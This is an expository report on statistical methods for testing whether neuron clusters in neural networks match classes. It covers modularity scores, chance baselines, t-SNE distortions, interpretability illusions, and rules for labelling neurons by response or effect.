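# Measuring whether neuron clusters reflect classes: scores, null hypotheses and statistical tests

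## What is compared when neuron clusters are compared with classes?

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetic function built from simple units called neurons. To understand a trained network, researchers often sort its neurons into groups, or clusters, and ask whether these correspond to the categories, or classes, that the network distinguishes. If one cluster handled cats and another handled trucks, a person could inspect, test or repair the network piece by piece. Whether such a correspondence exists is a statistical question that is easy to get wrong, because the clusters are groups of neurons and the classes are groups of inputs, such as images.

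In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 270 networks to read handwritten digits. Each network takes an image as 784 numbers, one per pixel, and passes them through two layers of 64 neurons to ten outputs, one per digit. A layer is a set of neurons that all take their input from the layer before. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, which are set in training and stay the same for every image, then adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes from image to image. The class label is the category that a person has assigned to the image, such as "3". In convolutional networks, the usual design for larger images, "neuron" in this report means a channel, which is one small filter applied at every position in the image.

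### How researchers form the clusters

Most methods begin with a graph in which each neuron is a point and each line between two neurons (an edge) has a number for the strength of their tie. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, computed these strengths from the weights, which requires no images. The strength is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers or, for two channels, the sum of the absolute values in the slice of filter that connects them. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, built graphs from activations as well as weights. For the activation graphs, they ran images through the network and used the squared Spearman correlation between each pair of neurons, which is high when the two neurons rank the images in nearly the same order or nearly opposite orders.

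Both recipes discard the sign, so a neuron that pushes the output towards "cat" can land in the same cluster as one that pushes it away. Calling this a cat cluster would hide that some of its neurons push the output away from "cat".

The next step is to divide the graph into clusters. Filan and colleagues scored a division by its normalized cut, which is the weight of the edges leaving each cluster divided by the total edge weight attached to its neurons, summed over all clusters. A low sum means that strong connections are mostly within clusters. No known method finds the best division quickly on a large graph, so they used spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. The algorithm builds a matrix from the graph (the normalized Laplacian) and uses its first *k* eigenvectors to give every neuron *k* coordinates, with strongly connected neurons close together. K-means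 then groups the neurons around *k* centres. The researcher chooses *k*, and the algorithm returns that many clusters whether or not the network contains any natural ones. Filan and colleagues used 12, and Hod and colleagues used 16 for smaller networks and 32 for large ones.

Some researchers cluster neurons without building a graph. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) describes a method that lists each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, runs k-means on the lists and replaces each cluster with one representative neuron. The method is meant to shrink the network and doesn't use classes.

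In community detection, a family of methods from network science, the algorithm determines the number of groups. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, applied it to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million pieces of text, they selected the five neurons per layer with the most influence on the predicted next token (a word or part of one). They linked neurons that were selected together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, then ran the Leiden algorithm on the resulting graph. They specified no tasks or categories in advance.

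### The modularity score Q

The most popular community-detection algorithms rest on a score called modularity, which Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, defined as

$$Q = \sum_i \left(e_{ii} - a_i^2\right)$$

Here $e_{ii}$ is the fraction of all edges that join two members of cluster *i*, and $a_i$ is the fraction of edge ends attached to members of cluster *i*. If edges fell without regard to the clusters, a fraction of about $a_i^2$ would lie inside cluster *i*. Q therefore measures how far the fraction of edges inside clusters exceeds the fraction expected from random wiring. For example, if two clusters each contain 40% of the edges and the remaining 20% run between them, each cluster has half of the edge ends, and Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Without the subtraction, the score would be useless, because putting every neuron in a single cluster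 would give a perfect score instead of zero. Newman showed in *Analysis of weighted networks* that the same formula works when edges have strengths, as neuron graphs require.

Newman and Girvan wrote that networks with strong community structure typically have a modularity (Q) between about 0.3 and 0.7. Random graphs can also reach that range, so a score within it is not enough to show community structure. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral considered 200 nodes in which every pair has a 2% chance of a link. A random division into seven groups would put about 8 links inside each group. The best division puts about 36 inside each, giving a Q of roughly 0.49. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some of them capture links that cluster by chance, and the optimizer finds those divisions.

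The chance level also depends on density. For random graphs with independent edges, McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, report that the highest attainable Q shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the average number of links per node. A Q of 0.3 could therefore be unremarkable in a sparse graph but striking in a dense one. They also warn against comparing an algorithm's division with random divisions of the same graph. Random divisions score below zero on average, so almost any optimized division will look impressive beside them. One of Newman's algorithms, from *Modularity and community structure in networks*, can leave a network whole when it finds no division with positive Q. This is better than always dividing the network, but it is a weak safeguard if random graphs also have divisions with positive Q.

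Maximizing Q can also hide small groups. McDiarmid and Skerman show that in a graph with *m* edges, the division with the highest Q never splits a disconnected piece with fewer than $\sqrt{2m}$ edges, even if that piece consists of two dense groups joined by a single edge. With 10,000 edges in the graph, the limit is about 141 edges. This is one reason Shilov and colleagues used a different objective with an adjustable resolution and pooled the clusters from six settings.

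It is also doubtful whether Q should be applied to neurons at all. Lange and colleagues point out that a "module" in graph theory is a densely connected group, whereas in engineering it is a part with its own function. In their digit networks, dropout (a training technique that randomly silences neurons) raised Q sharply. They attribute this to dropout making neurons near-copies of one another. Such copies form a very good cluster in the graph sense but are little evidence of a division of labour.

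### Neurons on one side, inputs on the other

Suppose an algorithm has divided the 64 neurons in one layer of the digit classifier into six clusters. The labels divide the test images into ten classes, but they don't assign neurons to classes. We therefore can't count how many neurons in cluster 4 are "threes" until we define what it means for a neuron to be a three.

The output neurons are an exception, because each stands for one digit by construction. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) describes networks in which the designer gives every neuron in every learned layer a fixed class, and training changes only the connection weights. In the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier, by contrast, a neuron's class depends on the rule a researcher chose for assigning it.

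Every comparison between clusters and classes therefore needs a step that connects the two. The most obvious way is to give each neuron a preferred class, for instance the class of images that produces its highest mean activation. Both groupings then cover the same 64 neurons, and a table can count the neurons in each combination of cluster and class. However, a neuron that is active for classes 3, 5 and 8 is assigned to only one of them.

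A researcher can instead switch a cluster off, which is called ablation or lesioning, and record how far accuracy falls for each class, without labeling any neurons. Hod and colleagues summarized the damage as the largest class-wise drop minus the smallest. A cluster would score 28 if removing it lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points on threes and 2 points on every other digit, but zero if accuracy fell by 30 points on every digit.

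The remaining way to link clusters to classes is to train a small classifier, usually called a probe, to predict an image's class from the activations of one cluster alone. If the probe succeeds, the cluster carries information about the class, but the network may not use that information. A few neurons chosen at random from the same layer may also predict the class just as well.

These ways of linking neurons to classes may not agree. Lange and colleagues compared clusters built from how neurons respond to inputs with clusters built from how neurons affect the network's output. Different similarity measures within each family produced much the same clusters, but there was little agreement between the two families. Preferred class is based on a neuron's response, while ablation damage measures its effect, so a set of clusters could plausibly match the classes by one test and not the other.

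Every method of comparing clusters with classes produces a number, and interpreting it requires three statistical terms. The null hypothesis is an exact statement of what "no relation" means, for example that a cluster is no more class-specific than randomly chosen neurons from the same layer. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The effect size is the strength of the relation, as distinct from the strength of the evidence that it exists.

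Hod and colleagues reported both p-values and an effect measure. They ranked each cluster against 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and turned the rankings into p-values. The effect measure is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where *x* is the cluster's score and *μ* is the mean score of the random groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means that the cluster scored about 10% higher than random neurons.

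### Four claims that need separate evidence

Research on neuron clusters can support four increasingly strong claims: that the network has clusters, that the clusters are associated with classes, that the network needs particular clusters for particular classes, and that the network consists of interpretable modules. Evidence for one claim does not by itself support the next.

The claim that a network has clusters concerns only its connections. Filan and colleagues tested it by shuffling the weights within each layer and clustering the shuffled network again. Six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, divided more cleanly than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Hod and colleagues used closely related clustering methods on VGG-16, one of the six architectures. Removing a cluster did less class-specific damage than removing random neurons, with effect measures between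 0.79 and 0.88. But a single synthetic image could excite a whole cluster modestly but consistently more than it could excite a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related visual features. These results show that a network can have real clusters without the class-specific role that a reader might assume. They do not rule out an association between clusters and classes, because Hod and colleagues did not assign preferred classes.

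Neurons can also be associated with a category without being selectively needed for it. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) studied recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, so the categories here are tasks, not image classes. It tested for double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience in which damaging one part impairs task A but spares task B, and damaging another part does the reverse. In networks with tanh activations, about 30% of neurons were specialized for one of two tasks, judged by how much their activity varied during each. Ablating neurons according to this specialization gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00, because collateral damage outweighed the selective effect. In networks with softplus activations, 74% of neurons were specialized and the score was 0.59. Neurons' responses are therefore some guide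 to the effects of removing them, but relying on responses alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the tanh networks.

Removing a cluster may ruin the network's performance on one class even if the cluster carries only a fragment of a computation spread over the whole network, so the damage does not show that the cluster is a module. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not identify what sub-task a group performs. Shilov and colleagues also tested whether a group is enough on its own. One of their communities has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. When they instead switched off all of the 86,016 neurons in those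 layers except the six and four others that are active on most kinds of text, the median was only 0.053.

This is much closer to what people mean by an interpretable module, since the group is small and a person can state its function in a sentence. But this result is about one group. Across the whole collection, the communities could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new texts, which is far from enough to show that the model consists of such parts.

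The claim about modules also differs from the others because modules need not match classes, or even consist of whole neurons. A group of neurons that detects edges, for example, would be interpretable but would serve every class of image. And in the tanh networks where ablating neurons had not shown a double dissociation, Saha and colleagues found one (a score of 0.37) after rotating the coordinates so that each part was a direction across many neurons. A mismatch between neuron clusters and classes is therefore evidence against a class-by-class division of the neurons, but not against other kinds of organization.

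## Why is a visible overlap weak evidence?

Researchers often judge by eye whether neuron clusters match classes. Lu (2019), in *Checking Functional Modularity in DNN By Biclustering Task-specific Hidden Neurons*, illustrates the idea with a hidden layer of 100 neurons, where 20 might serve to predict class "A" and another 20 to predict class "B". To support a claim like this, a researcher may plot the neurons as points in two dimensions, colour each by its preferred class, and cite the patches of colour as evidence. Researchers also commonly show the images that excite a cluster most (its top-activating examples) and bar charts of a few clusters' mean activation for each class. The researcher then gives the cluster a name, such as "the cat cluster".

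A figure showing that neuron clusters overlap with classes can be accurate and still be weak evidence, because it does not show how often a similar overlap would appear if the clusters were unrelated to the classes.

### How many cat clusters luck produces

Suppose a layer of 200 neurons falls into 40 clusters of five, and a random draw gives each neuron one of ten classes as its preferred class. By construction, clusters and classes are unrelated. Call a cluster a cat cluster if at least three of its five neurons prefer cats. The probability of this is

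$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 = 0.00856$$

where the terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five cat neurons. Any of the ten classes could supply a majority, and a cluster cannot have two majorities, so the chance that a cluster has some majority class is ten times as high, or about 0.086. On average, about 3.4 of the 40 clusters will have one. The chance of at least one is $1 - 0.9144^{40}$, or about 97%.

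A researcher who wants bar charts of three class-specific clusters could find them in about two out of three such random layers. Even if the researcher requires four matching neurons out of five, the chance that at least one cluster passes is still about 17%.

A chance match is much less likely if the researcher picks the class before looking. The probability that at least one cluster has a cat majority by chance is about 29%, compared with 97% if a majority of any class counts. Uneven preferences also raise the chance level. If 30% of the neurons prefer cats, an average of about 6.5 out of 40 clusters will have a cat majority by chance, which is one reason the choice of null hypothesis matters.

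### Missing denominators and flexible names

Bar charts of three clusters that each have a majority class look the same whether the researcher found only those three or found 30. In the random layer above, three such clusters out of 40 would be slightly fewer than expected by chance, while 30 would be far more. The reader needs to know how many clusters the researcher inspected and how many had a majority class.

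Broad names make the problem worse because more clusters fit them by chance. Suppose six of the ten classes are animals, and we call a cluster an "animal cluster" if at least four of its five neurons prefer an animal. A random cluster meets this standard with probability 0.34, so the random layer would contain about 13 animal clusters.

A researcher who names a cluster after inspecting its top images can also adjust the name to fit whatever they show, so those images can't refute it. If they show cats, dogs and a fur coat, the researcher can call the cluster a "fur cluster", and if they also include a truck, the researcher can call it a cluster for "large objects in the foreground". The name becomes a testable claim only when the researcher says what result would refute it, such as fewer than three of the five neurons preferring cats on a new set of images.

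### Projections that exaggerate separation

Many coloured plots come from t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a page. It turns the distances between points into probabilities of being neighbours, then arranges the points on the page so that their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that the method recovers well-separated clusters, which is a good reason to use it to look for them.

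A well-separated t-SNE plot does not imply well-separated data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that for any clustered dataset there is another with the same possible t-SNE plots and arbitrarily little separation. This is because adding a constant to every squared distance does not change the probability that point *j* is a neighbour of point *i*. That probability is the exponential of minus their squared distance (suitably scaled), divided by the sum of such exponentials over all other points, so the constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

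For example, suppose points in two clusters are 1 unit from members of their own cluster and 2 units from members of the other. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104. The distances are then 10.05 and 10.20, so the clusters have almost disappeared. The silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, falls from 0.5 to about 0.015, out of a maximum of 1. Yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots before and after the change.

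Bergam and colleagues also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 biological cells, and its plot was hard to distinguish from the original. The impostor kept the order of the distances, so close neighbours in the original stayed close. A patch of cat-coloured neurons on a t-SNE plot may therefore reflect a real tendency of those neurons to resemble one another, but the white space around the patch doesn't show how strong that tendency is.

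It also matters what the colours and points represent. If the colours show clusters instead of preferred classes, the plot only repeats the clustering. If the points are images instead of neurons, separate patches show that the layer as a whole distinguishes the classes, which a classifier is trained to do. They give no information about groups of neurons.

### Convincing interpretations that failed a control

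*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were all questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and often began with a date, while those from novels described characters pulling objects out of coats and briefcases. Each set suggested a clear interpretation, but the three interpretations were unrelated.

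To find out how general this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set contained a pattern. Some sets came from 25 randomly chosen neurons, some came from 33 random directions (randomly weighted mixtures of all the neurons), and 29 sets contained random sentences. Two annotators rated each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
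|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

A neuron's top sentences share far more than random sentences do, so the annotators did not imagine all of the patterns. But random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so a pattern is no evidence that the individual neuron is a meaningful unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the farthest sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, which helps explain why they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. Many of the patterns had broad names, such as "quoted speech".

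The annotators were another source of error. At least one of the two saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, and individual annotators reported from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set examined. They did not know which sets were random, whereas a researcher who knows which cluster is supposed to represent cats has more reason to find cats in it.

A second kind of control replaces the trained network with a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a BERT with random weights in which many components of the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. The title refers to a similar finding from a 2009 study, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of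 spots tested.

Correcting for many tests removes that error, but another experiment in the paper is harder to dismiss. Probes trained on 1,000 film-review sentences predicted sentiment from every layer of the trained BERT much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Words such as "awful" indicate sentiment, and some of that information survives even in a random network. The middle layers of the trained network did, however, beat the random copies at predicting parts of speech. The last layers of another model, Pythia-160m, clearly beat versions with randomized layers at predicting the coordinates of places from their names.

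The names given to features have the same weakness. Much recent work on language models studies the "latents" of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on the model Gemma-2-2B, along with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. For 200 latents from each, one language model wrote a description based on the latent's top-activating text. Another then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the latent. Half of the passages did.

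Descriptions of ordinary latents had an average accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.88 when the dictionary's directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. Descriptions from the constrained versions included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which would look convincing in a figure. The control was not completely random, because the part that determines when a latent is active was still trained. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed that part at random values instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

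The paper's claim that the random baselines "match" trained autoencoders is also too strong. Over three training runs, the fully trained versions were significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30 comparisons, at predicting a concept from a single latent in 21, and at editing facts in 20. The description scores come from only one run. The safer conclusion is that a good description does not establish that the autoencoder learned the thing described during training. The researchers present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

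Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the autoencoder. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, description scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped. Scores were near chance when random noise replaced the words in the input. The descriptions of the random models' latents could be correct, because those latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which is easy to describe and requires no learning. In the trained models, latents in later layers were less tied to single tokens. A measure of how widely a latent's activity was spread across tokens separated the trained models from the random ones, which the description score often failed to do.

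Even an accurate description of a feature in a trained network may be a poor guide to what the feature does. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and measured how the model's output changed. The direction of the change was rarely consistent across contexts.

### From inspection to a blinded test

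Clusters are still worth inspecting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for formal testing but explicitly exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Inspection can also reveal structure that has no label. For example, Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". These neurons would score poorly against any ordinary list of topics or tasks.

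A control needs to reject bad interpretations without also rejecting good ones. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues proposed a technical definition of an interpretability illusion for methods that swap parts of a model's activations between inputs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition.

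Blinded rating with decoys can do both. For each real cluster, the researcher makes a decoy from a random group of neurons of the same size in the same layer. The researcher then displays both groups in the same way, for example by showing the 20 images that excite each group most, taken from images not used in the clustering. A rater who does not know which is which sees the two displays side by side and picks the one that better fits a single class from a list fixed in advance. The pairs should cover all the clusters or a random sample of them, so that nobody can leave out clusters that fit poorly.

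If the clusters are no more class-specific than the decoys, the rater will be right about half the time. The chance of getting at least 15 of 20 pairs right by guessing is about 2%, so the researcher can announce beforehand that a score below 15 will count as a failure. The proportion correct is also an effect size, since 20 out of 20 indicates a much more visible difference than 15. Using several raters and reporting their disagreements would be wise, given how much the BERT annotators differed.

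The decoys have to suit the claim. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had used only random sentences as decoys, the neurons would have seemed to pass the test. For a claim about how neurons group together, random images would be similarly easy to beat, and random groups of neurons are a fairer comparison. The wording of the question also matters. Neurons clustered by their activations respond to similar images by construction, so their displays may look more uniform than the decoys' even if they share only a colour or texture. Raters asked which group is more coherent would favour that uniformity, so asking which group better fits one of the listed classes is closer to the actual claim.

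## How is a neuron assigned to a class?

A human rater can decide which class a group of neurons fits best, but a formula is quicker and gives the same answer every time. Several formulas are in use, and they can assign the same neuron to different classes.

### Rules that use the neuron's response

The simplest rule is the one already mentioned, highest mean activation. If $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, and class $k$ has $n_k$ images, the class mean is

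$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{x \in k} a(x)$$

The rule returns a class even if all the means are nearly equal, or if two or three unusual images produce the highest mean.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a measure from neuroscience to capture how far the top class stands out. Their class selectivity index is

$$S = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

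where $\mu_{max}$ is the highest class mean and $\mu_{-max}$ is the average of the others. The index is 0 for a neuron with the same mean for every class and 1 for a neuron that is active for only one. It doesn't offer a second opinion about which class to choose. If activations are never negative, computing the index for each class in turn always ranks the classes in the same order as their means.

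The index can also misjudge how selective a neuron is. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, constructed a neuron that responds to only one image, which scores a perfect 1. Another constructed neuron responds strongly to everything but always slightly more to one class, and it scores 0.06. Many newer networks also allow negative activations, which can push the index far outside its range. For example, means of 0.3 and −0.2 give 0.5/0.1 = 5. A variant in *Feature contamination* (2024) keeps the score in range by using absolute values in the denominator, but any neuron whose two means have opposite signs then scores almost exactly 1, even if both means are tiny.

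A third rule asks how well the activation separates one class from the rest. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random image from class $k$ excites the neuron more than a random image from outside it, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC}_k = P\big(a(x) > a(y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(a(x) = a(y)\big), \quad x \in k,\; y \notin k$$

A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The preferred class is the one with the highest AUC.

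Here is an invented neuron on which the rules disagree, with ten images in each of three classes:

| Class | Activations | Mean | Selectivity index | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 40 on two images, 0 on eight | 8 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Dogs | 6 on all ten | 6 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Trucks | 1 on all ten | 1 | −0.75 | 0.40 |

This neuron is a cat neuron by mean activation but a dog neuron by AUC. Its AUC for cats is worse than chance because eight of the ten cats do not activate it at all. Both assignments are valid, since a few very strong responses can raise the mean, whereas AUC depends on how consistently the neuron responds more to one class than to the others, regardless of the size of the difference.

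Real neurons show the same conflict. Gale and colleagues describe a neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier, whose highest mean activation was for maypoles, with an index of 0.813. Chainsaws came second, with 0.808. But among the 100 images that activated the neuron most strongly, the most common class was orangutans, with only 14 images.

A neuron can have a high AUC for a class even when most of the images that activate it belong to other classes. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and a neuron is active on 95% of the images in one class and 5% of all other images. Its AUC for that class is 0.95, but only about 2% of the images that activate it belong to the class. The AUC also depends on how ties are counted, and a neuron that is silent on most images produces many ties. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) prints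 a formula that gives ties no credit, so a neuron that never responds to anything would score 0 instead of 0.5.

The AUC also tends to favour labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, took labels that fitted neurons well and removed each label from a random half of its images. A sound measure should give the damaged label a lower score, but this version of the AUC did so for only about 53% of neurons. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between activation and class membership passed the test. When classes are the same size, correlation ranks them in the same order as mean activation does, so it would also choose cats for the invented neuron. But the correlation is only 0.22, a sign that the label fits badly.

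### Rules that use the neuron's effect

A neuron can respond to dogs and still count as evidence against them. Attribution estimates how much the neuron contributes to each class output $z_k$, the score that the network gives class $k$ before turning its scores into probabilities. A common version multiplies the activation by the rate at which the output changes with it, then averages over the images of the class:

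$$A_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{x \in k} a(x)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a}$$

In the last hidden layer, the derivative is the weight from the neuron to the output. If the invented neuron has weights of 0.1 to "cat", −0.5 to "dog" and 0.2 to "truck", its attributions are 0.8, −3 and 0.2. The rule assigns the neuron to cats, even though dogs have the highest AUC, because the neuron raises the "cat" output most and lowers the "dog" output.

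Attribution fails when a neuron raises every output by the same amount, because the attributions are large but the predicted probabilities don't change. Subtracting the neuron's average contribution across all outputs fixes this. A harder problem arises in earlier layers, where the derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change in activation and can be zero even when switching the neuron off would change the prediction.

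Ablation, applied to one neuron instead of a cluster, gives the most direct rule. The preferred class is the one with the largest fall in accuracy:

$$D_k = \text{accuracy}_k(\text{intact}) - \text{accuracy}_k(\text{neuron off})$$

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed individual neurons from an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Assigning each neuron to the class whose accuracy falls most would make this one a youth hostel neuron.

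Damage is zero for any neuron with a near-copy that can replace it, whatever the neuron's function. Damage is also noisy. The ImageNet validation set that Zhou and colleagues used has 50 images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points. Suppose removing a neuron has no class-specific effect, but gives each image a 1% chance of becoming wrong and a 1% chance of becoming right. With 1,000 classes, the chance that at least one class loses eight points or more is about 65%. If that happens, the rule would name such a class as the neuron's preferred one.

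How often response and effect point to the same class is partly known. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the most damaged class from a neuron's selectivity for all 365 classes. On networks it had not seen, it was right for 38% of neurons. This is far better than guessing, but selectivity still gave the wrong answer for most neurons. (Whether selective neurons matter to the network's overall performance is a separate question.)

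### What a single label hides

The bed neuron responds to a feature that several classes share, and it gets the label "youth hostel" because that class happens to depend on it most. For one neuron in the image classifier ResNet18, Bykov and colleagues found that the best label of up to three terms was "recreational vehicle" or "trailer truck" or "garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. A rule that allows only one class per neuron would keep just one of these three vehicles.

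Near-ties are common. Gale and colleagues found that in AlexNet's last hidden layer, the selectivity index averaged 0.848 for the top class and 0.831 for the runner-up. Some neurons have no class. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) omits several neurons from a table because no image activated them.

The right label may also be missing from the list. Bykov and colleagues' method first labeled another ResNet18 neuron "African chameleon", and nothing in that result showed that the label was wrong. When they added images with Chinese and Latin watermarks, the method changed the label to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

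One remedy is to label neurons that fail a minimum standard "unassigned". *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) confirmed a neuron's label only if at least 80% of a new set of images matching the label activated the neuron, then tested the confirmed labels on held-out images. For one neuron, the label "cross walk" was confirmed with 88.7%. However, a researcher can improve the apparent match between clusters and classes by raising the standard until only neurons that fit the classes well remain. Researchers therefore need to fix the standard in advance and report the number of unassigned neurons in each cluster.

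Soft membership divides each neuron among the classes, for example in proportion to its class means. The invented neuron would be 53% cat, 40% dog and 7% truck. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses a simpler version, which lists the fewest classes that together account for a chosen share of the neuron's strongest activations. Proportions don't show how strongly a neuron responds overall. An almost inactive neuron with means of 0.008, 0.006 and 0.001 would get the same memberships as the invented one.

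Of the remedies, a neuron-by-class matrix loses the least information. It has a row for each neuron, a column for each class, and a mean, AUC or damage score in every cell. Consider two neurons with means of (8, 6, 1) and (6, 8, 1) for cats, dogs and trucks. A single label puts them in different classes, but their rows have a correlation of 0.85, which shows that they behave alike. However, scores designed to compare two groupings don't apply directly to the matrix. For most studies it makes sense to keep the matrix as the main record and derive single labels from it when a score requires them.

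### How reliable are the labels?

A neuron's preferred class is estimated from a limited number of images, so it can be wrong even when the assignment rule is good. Suppose a neuron's true mean activations are 5.0 for cats and 4.8 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 4 within each class. With 50 images per class, the difference between the two measured means has a standard error of 0.8, so the neuron is correctly assigned to cats only about 60% of the time. With 5,000 images per class, the assignment would be correct about 99% of the time. Wrong image labels add further errors, and using more images does not remove them if the same two classes are always confused.

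An assignment method can be tested on output neurons, because their true classes are known. Using 20,000 ImageNet images, Bykov and colleagues' AUC method recovered the correct class for 73% to 87% of output neurons, depending on the network. Hidden neurons can't be checked this way, and there is little reason to expect the method to do better on them.

What a researcher can measure for hidden neurons is consistency. The procedure is to split the images of each class at random into two halves, assign every neuron a preferred class from each half separately, and count how often the two match. Repeating this over many random splits gives a stable figure. Some matches happen by luck. If $m$ is the match rate and $c$ is the rate expected by chance (10% for ten equally common preferred classes), the corrected reliability is

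$$R = \frac{m - c}{1 - c}$$

This figure limits how well any clustering can appear to do. Suppose a layer has many neurons, divided equally among ten true classes, and each half of the data gives a neuron the correct label 80% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. The two labels will match for $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/9$, or about 64% of neurons, so $R$ is about 0.60. In a perfect clustering, where each cluster contains all the neurons of one true class and no others, 80% of neurons will carry the expected label. The adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement over pairs of neurons and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for identical groupings, will also be about 0.60 between these clusters and the measured labels. The two values are equal because two neurons of the same true class share a measured label as often as the two halves of the data give one neuron the same label.

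In such a layer, a score of 0.3 is half the attainable maximum, so comparing it with 1 would underrate the clustering. The ceiling is approximate. It is somewhat higher for labels from all the images, because they are more accurate than labels from half of them. It also holds only if the clusters do not share the labels' errors, which they might if the researcher built both from the same activations.

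Even when the match rate is high, the labels could change with a different dataset, because both halves come from the same collection. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) labeled 123 neurons, once with each of two collections of annotated photographs. For 69 of them, the two labels were very different concepts. Only 7 of those 69 responded strongly to both concepts, so neurons that represent two concepts explain few of the differences.

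Resampling can also show which individual labels are unreliable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws many new datasets with replacement from the original images and labels the neuron on each. A neuron labeled "cat" in 55% of the draws and "dog" in 45% is a good candidate for soft membership or the unassigned category.

### Tasks, topics and skills in language models

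Each ImageNet image is labelled with one of 1,000 classes, but a language model has no such list of tasks or topics, so the analyst has to supply the categories. For task labels, the analyst runs the model on several sets of prompts, such as translation and arithmetic, and applies one of the rules above with tasks in place of classes. For topic labels, a person or another model marks passages by subject, such as law or medicine. Skill labels also require a judgement about which skills a question needs. For example, a mathematics word problem needs both reading and arithmetic.

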